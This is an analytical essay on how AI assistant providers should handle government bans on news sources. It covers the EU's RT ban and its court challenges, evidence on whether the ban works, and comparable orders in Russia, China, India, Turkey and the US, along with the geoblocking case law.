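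The General Court gave the least reasoning on the part of the judgment that matters most to the user in Berlin. RT France had argued that the public has its own right to receive information, whatever the broadcaster deserves. The court answered in one sentence that if it is justified to stop the broadcasts, it is all the more justified to stop the public receiving them. But a historian's reason for reading RT doesn't depend on whether RT deserves a hearing. The media law scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, raise "serious questions" about the court's reasoning and say the judgment is arguably a "deeply-problematic application" of the law it relied on.

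The judges also pointed to a United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war". This strongly supports the ban on RT France, given what it broadcast in the first days of the invasion, but offers weaker support for banning some of the outlets that the Council added later. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) cites the legal scholar Baade, who had argued before the ruling that the same justification couldn't readily extend to other outlets. The judges had no reason to examine anything that Rossiyskaya Gazeta or Oriental Review had published.

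RT France appealed on 27 September 2022, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). In January 2023 Euronews (2023) reported that the channel was closing because the French authorities had frozen its bank accounts under a later round of sanctions, and Espreso's *French court declares Russia Today France bankrupt* reports that a court in Nanterre then put the company into liquidation. When the General Court relied on the RT France ruling in 2025, it did not mention an appeal, although it noted the appeals in other cases it cited. This suggests that the appeal ended without a judgment, in which case the EU's highest court never ruled on RT France's arguments about free speech.

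### The Dutch internet providers and the limits of foreign policy

An AI company's position is closer to that of the three Dutch internet providers in the General Court's *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025). The ban required A2B Connect, BIT and Freedom Internet to help stop propaganda that nobody had accused them of spreading. Their supporters included the Dutch and European journalists' associations and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *European court dismisses invalidity action over EU content blockade for ISPs* (2025).

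Their broadest argument was that the Council had used foreign policy powers to regulate the media, which is also the main legal criticism of the EU's power to adopt the ban. An ordinary media law would have needed the European Parliament's agreement and much more time. Under the existing media rules, national regulators decide whether to punish a broadcaster for its content, and the companies pointed out that six member states had already acted against Russian outlets that way. Even people with no sympathy for RT can worry about letting ministers bypass both the Parliament and the regulators by adding a line to an annex that bans a newspaper across the EU.

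The General Court gave much the same answer as it had given RT France. Propaganda campaigns are part of "the arsenal of modern warfare", so a response to them can be foreign and security policy even if it also affects the media. A national regulator can act only within its own country, whereas the Council could act at once across the EU. The Parliament did have some involvement. On the day the Council adopted the ban, the Parliament passed a resolution urging member states to suspend the licences of all Russian state channels. But a resolution isn't a vote on a legal text, and the Commission's president had announced the ban two days earlier.

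Bogdanova (2025), in *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda*, welcomes the ruling as a justification for using sanctions against new kinds of threat. The appeal to urgency is convincing for a measure that the Council adopted five days after the invasion, but less so for still using the same instrument more than four years later, because the EU has had ample time to write a media law.

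The companies also relied on freedom of expression, arguing that they were neutral carriers, that the ban would force them to filter everything, and that it was pointless because people across the EU could still open RT's website. The judges did not decide whether an internet provider has any right of its own to impart information. They held that even if it has one, the ban affects only a few outlets and leaves the companies free to carry everything else. To be effective, the ban had to cover every means of distribution, and difficulties in applying it did not make it unsuitable. The judges also held that the companies could not invoke their users' right to information, because a company can't sue over a right that belongs to someone else.

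An AI provider composes answers, so it has a better claim than an internet provider to be expressing something itself, but it can hardly claim to be a neutral carrier. It would run into the same obstacle if it tried to argue on behalf of its users, so a reader or journalist may have to bring that case. No reader or journalist brought either of the two challenges.

The Dutch companies lost, and their coalition was considering an appeal when the judgment came out. Their case nevertheless supports obeying the ban in the meantime, because it shows that companies can try to overturn a ban in court instead of ignoring it. Bogdanova reads the ruling as strengthening the case law that lets companies not on a sanctions list challenge a sanctions regulation, and a successful challenge could annul the regulation for everyone. This route remains uncertain because the judges dismissed the case on its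 merits without deciding whether the companies were entitled to bring it.

### What users lose

Some arguments against the ban are not arguments for disobeying it. For example, when RT France lost its court challenge to the ban in 2022, VOA reported that the Kremlin's spokesman had promised "similar measures of pressure" on Western media in Russia. That may be a good reason for the Council to repeal the ban, but an AI company wouldn't help Western correspondents in Moscow by summarising RT for users in Berlin. Only the losses to its users bear on the company's own decision.

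The ban most directly harms adults who ask for RT by name. They know what they are asking for, and the Charter protects their freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority". But many people who get RT's content from an assistant haven't asked for it. The ISD analyst who received a reposted RT article from ChatGPT had asked about Ukrainian war crimes. The right to receive information is therefore a much stronger argument for answering explicit requests than for leaving RT in general search results. Article 2f doesn't make this distinction, so a provider can't legally make an exception for explicit requests.

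Researchers and journalists have to read propaganda to describe it, and Article 2f contains no explicit exception for research. Reading RT is not an offence, though, so a specialist who reads Russian and knows where to find RT's sites loses little if an assistant won't fetch them. The loss is greater for a local reporter or a teacher who would have relied on the assistant to find articles, translate them and compare them with other accounts. The provider can reduce that loss by letting the assistant analyse articles that users supply. If a teacher pastes in an article and asks what is misleading about it, the analysis gives her no RT content that she didn't already have. That use is probably safe, though no court has considered it.

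The ban also covers harmless material, such as football scores and the text of statutes in Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The Dutch companies objected that the Council had not tried to separate unlawful items from lawful ones, and that disinformation isn't in itself unlawful. This is a real defect, but under the alternative someone would have to decide, article by article, what counts as propaganda. For an assistant, that would usually be the provider. A blunt rule about named outlets at least leaves the provider less room to impose its own opinions.

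Withholding sources can also make users distrust an assistant. A user who discovers that her assistant has been leaving out Russian outlets may wonder what else it leaves out. Caesmann and colleagues mention theoretical work on autocracies in which censorship reveals that the authorities are trying to control information and drives some readers away. That work concerns governments and newspapers, so it is at most suggestive about assistants. Much of the distrust probably comes from discovering that an omission was concealed, which a provider can prevent by disclosing the omission.

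### Whether the ban works

These losses would be easier to accept if the ban clearly reduced the influence of Russian propaganda. The best evidence on its immediate effect comes from a study by Caesmann and colleagues of 775,616 English-language tweets about the war, from 19 February to 15 March 2022. They scored each tweet by whether its language was closer to that of Russian or of Ukrainian government accounts. They compared the change in scores in five EU countries with the change in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had no ban at the time. News from the front reached all seven countries, so a difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the ban.

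The ban had an effect at first. Among users who had replied to or retweeted the banned outlets before, the average pro-Russian slant fell by 63.1%. The drop came mostly from the quarter of these users with the strongest slant, and even among them it was only 0.15 standard deviations, so the percentage makes the change sound larger than it was. The share of their tweets that were clearly pro-Russian did not change significantly. Users with no previous contact with the outlets shifted less, by 17.3%, but they retweeted less pro-Russian material, perhaps because less of it reached them.

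The effect on the outlets' former contacts faded within days and by the second week was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Other accounts may have filled the gap. The most active suppliers of pro-Russian content seemed unaffected by the ban, and a very small group of the most active among them may even have posted more. The study had to stop after two weeks because Britain then adopted a ban too. It also measures what people wrote in English on one platform, not what Europeans believed.

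Russian outlets adapted. *Partial Mobilization* (2023), which tracked links from Russian media sites and 732 channels on the messaging service Telegram, found that the sites linked slightly less to Twitter after the invasion and that the channels linked less and less to YouTube. The use and promotion of Telegram rose dramatically. The EU ban doesn't fully explain these changes, because Western platforms also removed Russian outlets and Russia blocked some of those platforms.

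By 2025 the ban was poorly enforced. For *Holding the line* (2025), ISD tested 58 web addresses belonging to the 26 listed outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked access in only 247 of the 1,044 tests, under a quarter. The three German providers each blocked between 25 and 33 of the addresses. In Italy one provider blocked more than two-thirds and the other two blocked none, and in Slovakia none of the three blocked any. Nine of the 18 providers blocked RT's main address, but only one blocked Sputnik's English-language site. ISD partly blames the Commission, which names the banned outlets without listing their web addresses.

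More blocking did not consistently mean fewer visitors. Five of the addresses each drew more than 50,000 visitors a month from Germany, where providers blocked the most, while none drew more than 30,000 from Italy, where most of the tests met no block. Germany has more people, and users can get round the usual kind of block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. Most of the addresses had fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors across the six countries. The audit has no figures from before the ban, so it can't be used to estimate how many more people would read these sites if they were freely available. It does show that banned material was still circulating in May 2025, when about 2,450 accounts on X posted some 49,100 links to it.

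A provider could take this evidence as a reason to obey the ban or to ignore it. If RT is a few clicks away for most Europeans, removing it from an assistant does little for security. But a determined reader also loses little, which weakens the objection based on her right to information. The quick recovery on Twitter also suggests that when a provider drops RT from its search results, an unlisted site that repeats the same claims may take its place.

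None of these studies looked at assistants, and the effect of propaganda in their answers may well depend on the question. One sentence from RT in a long answer about energy prices probably changes few minds. But a user who asks who shelled a town in Donbas may have no opinion yet and accept what she reads. She can also believe a false statement of fact and pass it on without changing her politics.

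### Whether obeying takes a side

Critics of the ban can fairly say that it isn't neutral between sources. When RT France complained of discrimination, the General Court replied that the company had not identified anyone in a comparable situation who had been treated better. But the court defined a comparable situation as being under the control of the Russian leadership. This excluded every other government's broadcaster, so the judgment isn't evidence that the EU holds all state media to one standard.

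The ban is not quite neutral between viewpoints, because the Council chose the outlets partly for their arguments about the war. A provider that obeys it is applying a rule with a political motive.

An assistant that obeys the rule need not favour either side, though, because it can still take the Russian position from other sources. The provider takes a side only if it leaves out that position along with the outlet, which can happen by accident. If a listed outlet is the only one to report civilian deaths on the Russian side of the border, the assistant will miss them unless it looks for another source.

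Carrying RT without a label takes a side more clearly. One RT report the judges examined presented Ukraine as solely responsible for shelling Donbas, and mentioned neither the Ukrainian authorities' account nor the international dispute over who was firing. If an assistant summarises that report in calm language without naming the source, the user reads one party's accusation as the assistant's own claim. The judges criticised RT's presenters for roughly the same thing, letting partisan claims pass unchallenged. Unfiltered retrieval, which some people defend as the neutral option, still involves a choice about what the user reads when the search tool ranks RT highly.

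If neutrality were the only concern, the best policy would be to carry RT with a clear label and compare its account with others. EU law rules this out for users there, except perhaps for the short extracts that the Commission allows in reporting. Dropping RT while still explaining the Russian position is fairer than carrying it without a label.

A provider should therefore obey the ban, mainly because a company shouldn't choose which laws to follow when it can contest them in court. This argument covers only what the law prohibits, so it doesn't justify dropping unlisted outlets that share RT's opinions or refusing to discuss RT. The evidence that the ban curbs propaganda adds little to the case for obeying it and is too weak to justify either of those steps.

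## Choosing one rule for bans from different governments

The argument for obeying the EU ban is that elected governments adopted it and judges can annul it. Other governments also order companies to withhold news outlets, and in some of those countries voters can't remove the government and judges won't overrule it. A provider that drops RT for a user in Berlin but keeps an exiled Russian newspaper for a user in Moscow will have to explain the difference to Russian officials, and probably to its own staff.

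The provider could decide each demand as it comes, but it would then tend to give way to whichever government threatened it most. Four general rules are worth comparing:

1. Obey all: withhold in each country whatever its authorities want withheld there.
2. Obey none: ignore every source ban, whoever issues it.
3. The human-rights rule: obey a ban if it passes the test that human-rights treaties set for limits on free expression, and refuse it otherwise.
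4. The narrow rule: obey only what is legally binding, read it as narrowly as the wording allows, and leave the country if even that is too much.

### What the human-rights test requires

The test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that the EU's judges cited against RT France. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. These conditions are close to the Charter tests that the General Court applied to RT France, but the treaty limits the legitimate aims to protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. This excludes bans meant only to spare a government embarrassment.

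The treaty binds states, so a company has to work out its own responsibilities. The best-known guidance comes from the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Technology companies, campaign groups, investors and academics set it up in 2008, and its members include Google and Microsoft. *The GNI Principles* tell companies to comply with all applicable laws and to respect human rights. Where the two conflict, companies should honour human rights "to the greatest extent possible", which leaves open the hard question of how far they should go.

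The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* are more practical. A company that receives a blocking demand should insist that the government follow its own legal procedures, and ask for a written statement of the legal basis and the name of the responsible official. It should interpret the demand and the government's jurisdiction in the way that least harms free expression. If the demand looks overbroad or unlawful, the company should seek clarification and, in suitable cases, go to court. Members also promise not to enter voluntary agreements that restrict users' expression in ways the initiative's principles don't allow. Independent assessors review each member every two years, but the individual results are confidential, so outsiders learn little about any one company.

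None of this settles when a company should refuse outright. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, the Global Network Initiative declines to tell companies whether to enter or leave a country, though it expects them to study the effects on human rights first. Although the guidance uses the language of human rights, it is closer to the narrow rule than to the human-rights rule.

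### Russia and the price of refusing

Google tried something close to the human-rights rule in Russia. The main court record of what happened is *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), from the European Court of Human Rights. That court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose test for limits on expression is nearly the same as the UN treaty's.

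In early 2021 Google complied with the Russian takedown requests it considered legitimate and refused those aimed at political speech. That September the Russian regulator demanded that Google block eight YouTube videos and channels. Google hid five from users in Russia and refused to block the other three, including a video that supported opposition politicians such as Alexei Navalny. A Moscow court fined it 7.2 billion roubles (about €87 million), roughly 180 times what Google LLC, the defendant, had earned in Russia in 2020. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Google refused to block war reporting by independent news outlets, and the same court fined it about €360 million more.

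A provider that obeyed all local bans would have removed everything the Russian regulator wanted blocked, including Navalny's channel. People who favour that rule usually say each country should decide what its people may read. But Russians who wanted a different decision were losing the means to argue for one.

Obeying every government is also impossible when two of them demand opposite things. In 2020 Google suspended the accounts of Tsargrad, a Russian television channel whose owner was under American sanctions. A Moscow court ordered Google to restore them, with a penalty of 100,000 roubles a day that doubled every week. Google eventually restored access but not the channel's advertising income. A Russian bailiff decided this wasn't enough and transferred a billion roubles to Tsargrad from the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary. Tsargrad announced it would spend the money on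 supporting the invasion of Ukraine. Other channels, mostly state-owned or state-affiliated, then brought more than twenty similar claims, and the total that Russian courts recognised passed 16 trillion dollars.

This should also worry people who think AI companies should obey none of the bans. If a company defies a government but keeps money where that government can seize it, the money may end up funding the propaganda the company refused to carry.

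The human-rights test gives a clear answer in Google's case. The Strasbourg judges ruled unanimously for the company in July 2025. They doubted that the fines for refusing takedowns had any legitimate aim, and found them unnecessary in any case. The Russian courts had not checked whether the material was untrue, how many people saw it or what harm it did, and had treated any departure from the official account as a threat. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers Blackstone Chambers, the court had reached a similar conclusion that February, when Novaya Gazeta and 161 others challenged penalties and blocking orders for war reporting and anti-war statements.

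The judgment gave Google little else. It became final in October 2025, but Russia had left the Convention in 2022 and took no part in the case, and Google Russia had gone bankrupt. A provider that refuses Russia's orders has to be ready to lose its business there, and the narrow rule has roughly the same consequence.

Google won the case, but the judges added that companies that curate content, including by algorithm, have duties of care that can grow with their reach. An assistant curates far more than YouTube does, so a government could cite this passage to defend a well-made ban.

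But the judges also held that forcing Google to host Tsargrad interfered with Google's freedom of expression. A provider could rely on that ruling if a government ordered its assistant to include a state broadcaster. McGonagle (2025), in *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia*, describes platforms' right to expression as an emerging theme in the court's judgments. Muraca (2026), in *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC*, warns that the reasoning could weaken protection against the power of platforms in liberal democracies.

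### China's standard for choosing sources

China restricts sources of AI training data without relying on a list of outlets. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. Before collecting training data from a source, which can be a single web domain, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. After collecting data, the company must sample it again and apply the same limit.

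An appendix lists 29 kinds of content that count. Some, such as promoting terrorism or disclosing trade secrets, would worry a regulator anywhere. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". If 51 of 1,000 sampled articles from a foreign newspaper fall into any of these categories, the company must discard the other 949 as well. In effect, the company bans the source itself, and no official has to name the newspaper.

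The standard also covers what the model writes. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. Companies must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. They must also keep a bank of at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, so an assistant that refuses to talk about politics at all would fail.

It is unclear how binding this is. The "T" in *GB/T 45654-2025* marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* links the source checks in an earlier draft to Article 7 of China's binding 2023 regulations on generative AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the 2024 version was the benchmark for the security assessment under those regulations. A company that treated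 the standard as voluntary could therefore fail the assessment. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies are competing.

This exposes a weakness in the narrow rule, because "legally binding" is less clear than it sounds. A government can put its real demands in a non-binding document and then license only the companies that follow it. If a provider can't operate without complying with such a document, it has to count the document as binding.

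Obeying all local bans causes a worse problem because the Chinese standard applies to training. If a provider with only one model filtered its training to comply, the model's answers would also change in Berlin and Nairobi. Anyone who defends local bans because each country should decide for itself should object to that. The provider could avoid this by training a separate model for China, at considerable expense.

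Under the human-rights rule, the assistant would refuse to obey a ban on harming the national image, because that wording is too vague for a law and protecting the national image is not a legitimate aim. The narrow rule would also mean withdrawing the assistant from the country, because even a modest reading of "overthrow the socialist system" would prohibit ordinary political argument.

If foreign assistants left China, a student in Shanghai would be left with assistants like the three that gave RSF's testers no information about Liu Xiaobo, a drawback that supporters of leaving sometimes overlook. But a foreign assistant that stayed and complied with the bans would also have to omit him, so the student would gain little beyond a better coding tool.

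### India and Turkey

India and Turkey are harder, because both hold contested elections and both have courts that sometimes rule against the government.

India's main blocking power is section 69A of its Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order companies to withhold material on grounds such as national security and public order. The Supreme Court upheld the power in 2015, partly because officials must record their reasons in writing. But the rules under section 69A require everyone involved to keep the requests and the action taken confidential.

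After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, the government blocked 16 Pakistani YouTube channels, including those of the private broadcasters Dawn News and Geo News. In May, during the fighting with Pakistan that followed, The Wire, an Indian news site, said the government had blocked its whole website. X said the government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, including those of some international news organisations. In most cases, according to X, the government did not specify which posts broke the law. X blocked the accounts only in India, called this censorship, and said the law prevented it from publishing the orders.

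X followed something very like the narrow rule. It limited the blocking to India and told the public what it could. But readers there still lost access to 8,000 accounts because of orders they couldn't see, and many people who like the narrow rule in theory would find that hard to accept.

Under the human-rights rule, a provider would probably accept the aim of India's orders, since the country was in an armed conflict, but reject many of them as unexplained and far too broad. It would then have to defy an elected government in wartime while it had staff in the country, and X said such staff faced possible imprisonment. The provider could challenge the orders in court, but it might lose. In September 2025 the High Court of Karnataka dismissed X's challenge to a separate government system for takedown notices. It held that the constitutional right to free speech belongs to citizens, so a foreign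 company couldn't rely on it.

Turkey's best-known order against an AI product is a content ban. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of the output of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that prosecutors alleged that Grok's output insulted the president, the founder of the republic and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*.

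The order was narrower than the headlines suggested. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites the law professor Yaman Akdeniz, who said the order covered about 50 posts, and reports that Grok was still available in Turkey. xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted against hate speech. Grok had also just removed content that people said used antisemitic tropes and praised Hitler.

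A court can block 50 of Grok's posts because each post on X has an address, but it can't block answers the model hasn't written yet in the same way. To comply in advance, xAI would have to stop the model from insulting the president at all, and any filter that strict would also block satire and a fair amount of plain criticism. A provider that reads the order narrowly would hide the 50 posts in Turkey and change nothing else.

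That still means obeying a law that shields a president from mockery. The Strasbourg court held in 2021 that Turkey's special offence of insulting the president was incompatible with free expression, so the human-rights rule favours refusing at least that part of the order. A provider that judges each order separately could also help build a censorship system, even if no single order seemed serious enough to justify leaving the country. Global Voices cites a 2023 report that counted 219,059 blocked web addresses and 14,680 blocked news articles in Turkey.

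### The United States as the opposite pole

American law makes it very hard for the government to ban a foreign news source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law restricting mail from abroad that officials considered "communist political propaganda". The Post Office held such mail and sent the addressee a card to return if she wanted it delivered. If she didn't reply within 20 days, the Post Office assumed she didn't want that publication or any similar one. The Court found even this restriction unconstitutional because it made people request mail they had a right to read. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* calls it the first case to hold that the First Amendment includes a right to receive.

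The card was much milder than the EU's ban, which gives readers no way to opt in. If Congress required assistants to withhold RT until the user confirmed that she wanted it, *Lamont* would be a strong argument against the law. But the First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, so if OpenAI dropped RT for American users, *Lamont* would give them no claim against the company.

Congress has also limited sanctions through the Berman Amendment, a 1988 law that it widened in 1994. The law bars the president from using emergency economic powers to prohibit the import or export of informational materials in any format. The European Commission, by contrast, treats an outlet's content as an economic resource that an asset freeze can cover. The American exemption doesn't necessarily protect services to an outlet, which may be why Google cited sanctions when it suspended Tsargrad. An assistant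 that quotes a sanctioned outlet isn't obviously providing it a service, though.

Access isn't completely free in the United States, though. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The judges relied on the risk to Americans' data, not the content of the videos, but a foreign platform still faced a ban on national security grounds.

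Since 2025 the US government has directly attacked European speech rules. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, wrote to technology companies. He warned that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could be an unfair or deceptive practice under American law, especially if a company didn't disclose it. CyberInsider's *FTC warns tech giants against enabling foreign censorship and surveillance* names 13 recipients, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which all offer AI assistants.

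In December the State Department restricted visas for Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Heise online's *Freedom.gov* describes a February 2026 Reuters report that the government was planning a website to help Europeans get around content blocks in their own countries.

In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, rejects the accusation that Europe is censoring speech or discriminating between viewpoints. This argument defends the EU's general rules for platforms better than it defends the ban on RT, because the Council chose which outlets to ban partly for what they said about the war.

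The FTC letter is narrower than the political debate around it, and its most specific complaint is about companies that apply a foreign country's rules to people outside that country, often because one global policy is simpler to run. A provider that withholds RT only from users in the EU largely avoids this complaint, while one that drops RT everywhere to save effort is open to it. American pressure therefore gives a provider little reason to disobey the European ban and a good reason to apply it only in Europe. The US government wouldn't welcome a policy of ignoring all government bans either, because that would include US sanctions.

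### Whether the test is Western preference in disguise

The human-rights test lets a provider obey the EU's ban on RT and refuse Russia's ban on Novaya Gazeta. Critics can reasonably suspect that the test gives American companies a respectable excuse to favor friendly governments.

The legal texts don't support that suspicion very well. Russia, India and Turkey have all ratified the UN treaty, while China has signed it without ratifying. Article 20, on propaganda for war, is the part of the treaty that most helps the case against RT. The Soviet bloc supported that article when the UN drafted it, and most Western governments opposed it. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that protects its free-speech law from Article 20. A test based only on American preferences would leave the article out.

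The test also depends on facts that a provider can check without favoring one country over another. The General Court looked at what RT France had broadcast before it upheld the ban, while the Russian courts that fined Google examined neither the truth of the material nor its effects.

An honest use of the test also reveals faults in Western bans. The EU's ban covers Rossiyskaya Gazeta's printing of Russian statutes, which is very unlikely to threaten public order in EU countries. The ban can also be applied more broadly than its text requires. Van der Sar, in *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires*, reports that the Dutch internet providers' trade association compiled a list of more than 700 blocking targets from the lists of regulators in other countries. The list included the Chinese social network Weibo, the Indian social network ShareChat, and some pirate television services. An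 AI company that copied this list into its search filter would block two large social networks that the EU has never banned.

The charge has more force in close cases. Deciding whether a ban is "necessary" means judging how serious a threat is, and people find threats to their own side more convincing. The EU's judges gave the Council broad discretion over RT, while the Strasbourg judges gave Russia's measures their "closest scrutiny" without a Russian lawyer there to respond. Some of that difference is justified, because Russia was silencing criticism of its own government and the EU wasn't. But both courts are European, and a provider that relies on them has not consulted anyone in India or Turkey.

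A provider can check its decisions for bias by asking whether it would decide the same way if the countries were swapped. India blocked Pakistani channels during a conflict with Pakistan, which appears similar to the EU's ban on Russian ones. A provider that accepts national security as the EU's aim has to accept it as India's. It can still object that India published little of its reasoning and that Dawn and Geo are private companies, because it could make the same objections to a European ban. If it can't name a difference of that kind, the critics are right that its decision is biased.

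So the reply refutes the claim that the test always favours the West, but it doesn't show that a company in California can apply the test evenly. That is a reason not to let such a company use the test to choose which laws count.

### Combining the narrow rule with the test

The narrow rule is the best of the four for everyday decisions because it leaves the provider the least to decide. A lawyer can usually establish whether an order is binding and what it covers. The provider then needs the human-rights test only to decide which orders to fight in court and when to leave.

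A workable threshold for leaving a country is whether the assistant can still give users there an honest answer from other sources. Under the EU ban it can, since anyone else may report anything true that RT reports. In Turkey it mostly can, and in India it could in 2025, though with gaps it might not be allowed to explain fully. In Russia it can't, because the law forbids anyone to report plain facts about the war, and the Chinese standard has a similar effect on Chinese politics. A provider that stayed in Russia or China would have to mislead its users on the subjects where they most need a source other than the state.

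A provider can leave a country without blocking its users, by withdrawing its staff and money, keeping the service reachable and letting the government block it. GNI accepts such blocking as a possible result of following its principles. People in Moscow who know how to get round a block could still use the assistant, and the provider would have no employees there to be arrested.

Under this combination, the provider still obeys some bans that fail the human-rights test, such as the part of the Turkish order about the president. Strict defenders of free expression will object, and they have a point about the Turkish reader. But the alternative is for the provider to overrule courts and parliaments wherever it disagrees with them, and its local employees could go to prison for that.

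## Deciding which users a ban covers

A provider that decides to obey a ban must also decide whose answers to change. A ban on RT could apply only to users in the EU, to every user of a company based there, or to everyone in the world. A user in Berlin would lose RT in all three cases. A user in Nairobi could lose it in the second or third, despite having no vote in any of the countries that adopted the ban.

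Since 2000, courts have argued about which users a ban covers, first over an auction site and later over search engines and social media. None of the leading cases is about a ban on a news source, but the territorial problem is much the same. The usual compromise is geoblocking, withholding material from users in one territory while leaving it available elsewhere.

### Yahoo and the French bidders

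In 2000, people were selling Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site, and French law made it an offence to display it. Two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and the French Union of Jewish Students, took Yahoo to court in Paris. In May, the judge ordered the company to "dissuade and make impossible" any access to the Nazi auctions through yahoo.com. Yahoo replied that its servers and most of its customers were in the United States, that the First Amendment protected the listings, and that it had no technical means of complying.

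The judge asked three experts whether this last point was true. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) explains how they estimated the share of French users a website could identify. An association of French internet providers told them that 20.57% of connections came through companies whose addresses did not look French, which left just under 80% that did. A survey had found that 87% of people going online from home used the association's members. Multiplying these two shares, 80% and 87%, gives about 69%, and the experts settled on 70%.

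Most of the remaining users could not be located because of how their internet provider or employer connected them. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia, and large companies' private networks hid where their staff were. A few people deliberately used anonymising sites. Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, proposed asking anyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality, and thought the two methods together would catch close to 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped to design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie, that visitors from all over the world would have to answer a question aimed at French users, and that many would find it intrusive.

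In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a fine of 100,000 francs for each day of delay after that. He reasoned that displaying the objects in France broke French law wherever the server was. Yahoo also knew when it had French visitors, because it showed them advertisements in French. Cerf had conceded at the hearing that the 70% figure was achievable, and the judge did not insist on 100%.

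The experts had taken the order to cover French citizens as well as anyone connecting from France, but the judge treated a declaration of nationality only as a way to find out where someone was. It is sensible to apply source bans by location too. On that reading, the EU ban covers an American tourist in Berlin but not a German on holiday in New York.

The order left Americans free to bid, but the judge remarked that Yahoo already refused listings for human organs and live animals and could extend that ban to Nazi symbols at little cost. In January 2001 Yahoo largely did so, for users everywhere, and presented the change as its own decision.

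In 2001, a US federal court refused to uphold the order against speech that was legal in the United States, according to case files collected by the digital rights group EFF. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2004 because American courts had no jurisdiction over the French groups. The French advertisements were a large part of the Paris judge's reasoning, but Media Coalition, an American free-speech organisation, leaves them out when it describes the court as holding Yahoo liable "solely because the site is accessible to French citizens". The judge's reasoning would also be a problem for an AI company that sells subscriptions in euros but claims not to operate in Europe.

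### Google and the right to be forgotten

By 2015 the dispute had shifted to whether geoblocking was enough. *Google Spain* had given people the right to have links about themselves removed. Google took these links off its European sites, such as google.fr, but anyone in Paris could still find them on google.com. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, demanded that Google remove them from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google offered instead to hide the links on all versions, but only from people searching from the country where the person who requested the removal lived. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

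Google won on the main point. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine must remove the links in all member states but need not remove them elsewhere. The judges accepted that worldwide removal would protect people better, since a link seen in Canada can hurt someone in France, and that the EU could require it by law. But many countries do not recognise the right to be forgotten, or they weigh privacy against access to information differently. The wording of the EU's data protection laws did not show that lawmakers had meant to set that balance for people outside the EU, and European regulators had no procedure for agreeing on it with other countries.

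Google's geoblocking still had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links or at least "seriously" discourage them. This standard is more lenient than the one the CNIL wanted. Providers would benefit if it applied to the ban on RT, but no court has said that it does.

EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide removal, so the judges also left national authorities free to order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's decision in March 2020 because the CNIL had not done that weighing, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

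During the case, Google began using a user's location, rather than the web address, to decide which national version they saw. Most assistants have one address for the whole world, so their providers have to use location from the start.

### An Austrian politician and Facebook

Nine days after the Google judgment, the same court seemed to lean toward the opposite view. In 2016 a Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then the leader of the Austrian Greens, and called her a "corrupt oaf", among other things. She asked the Austrian courts to make Facebook remove the comment and any identical or equivalent ones. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Luxembourg court how far such an order could go, including whether it could require removal worldwide.

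The press release for the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019) states that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering content removed worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The court's reasoning was quite thin: the judges added no territorial limit because the directive on electronic commerce set none, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains.

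The two judgments conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. The Court of Justice ruled in Google's case that EU law does not *require* worldwide removal, and in Facebook's that EU law does not *forbid* a court to order it.

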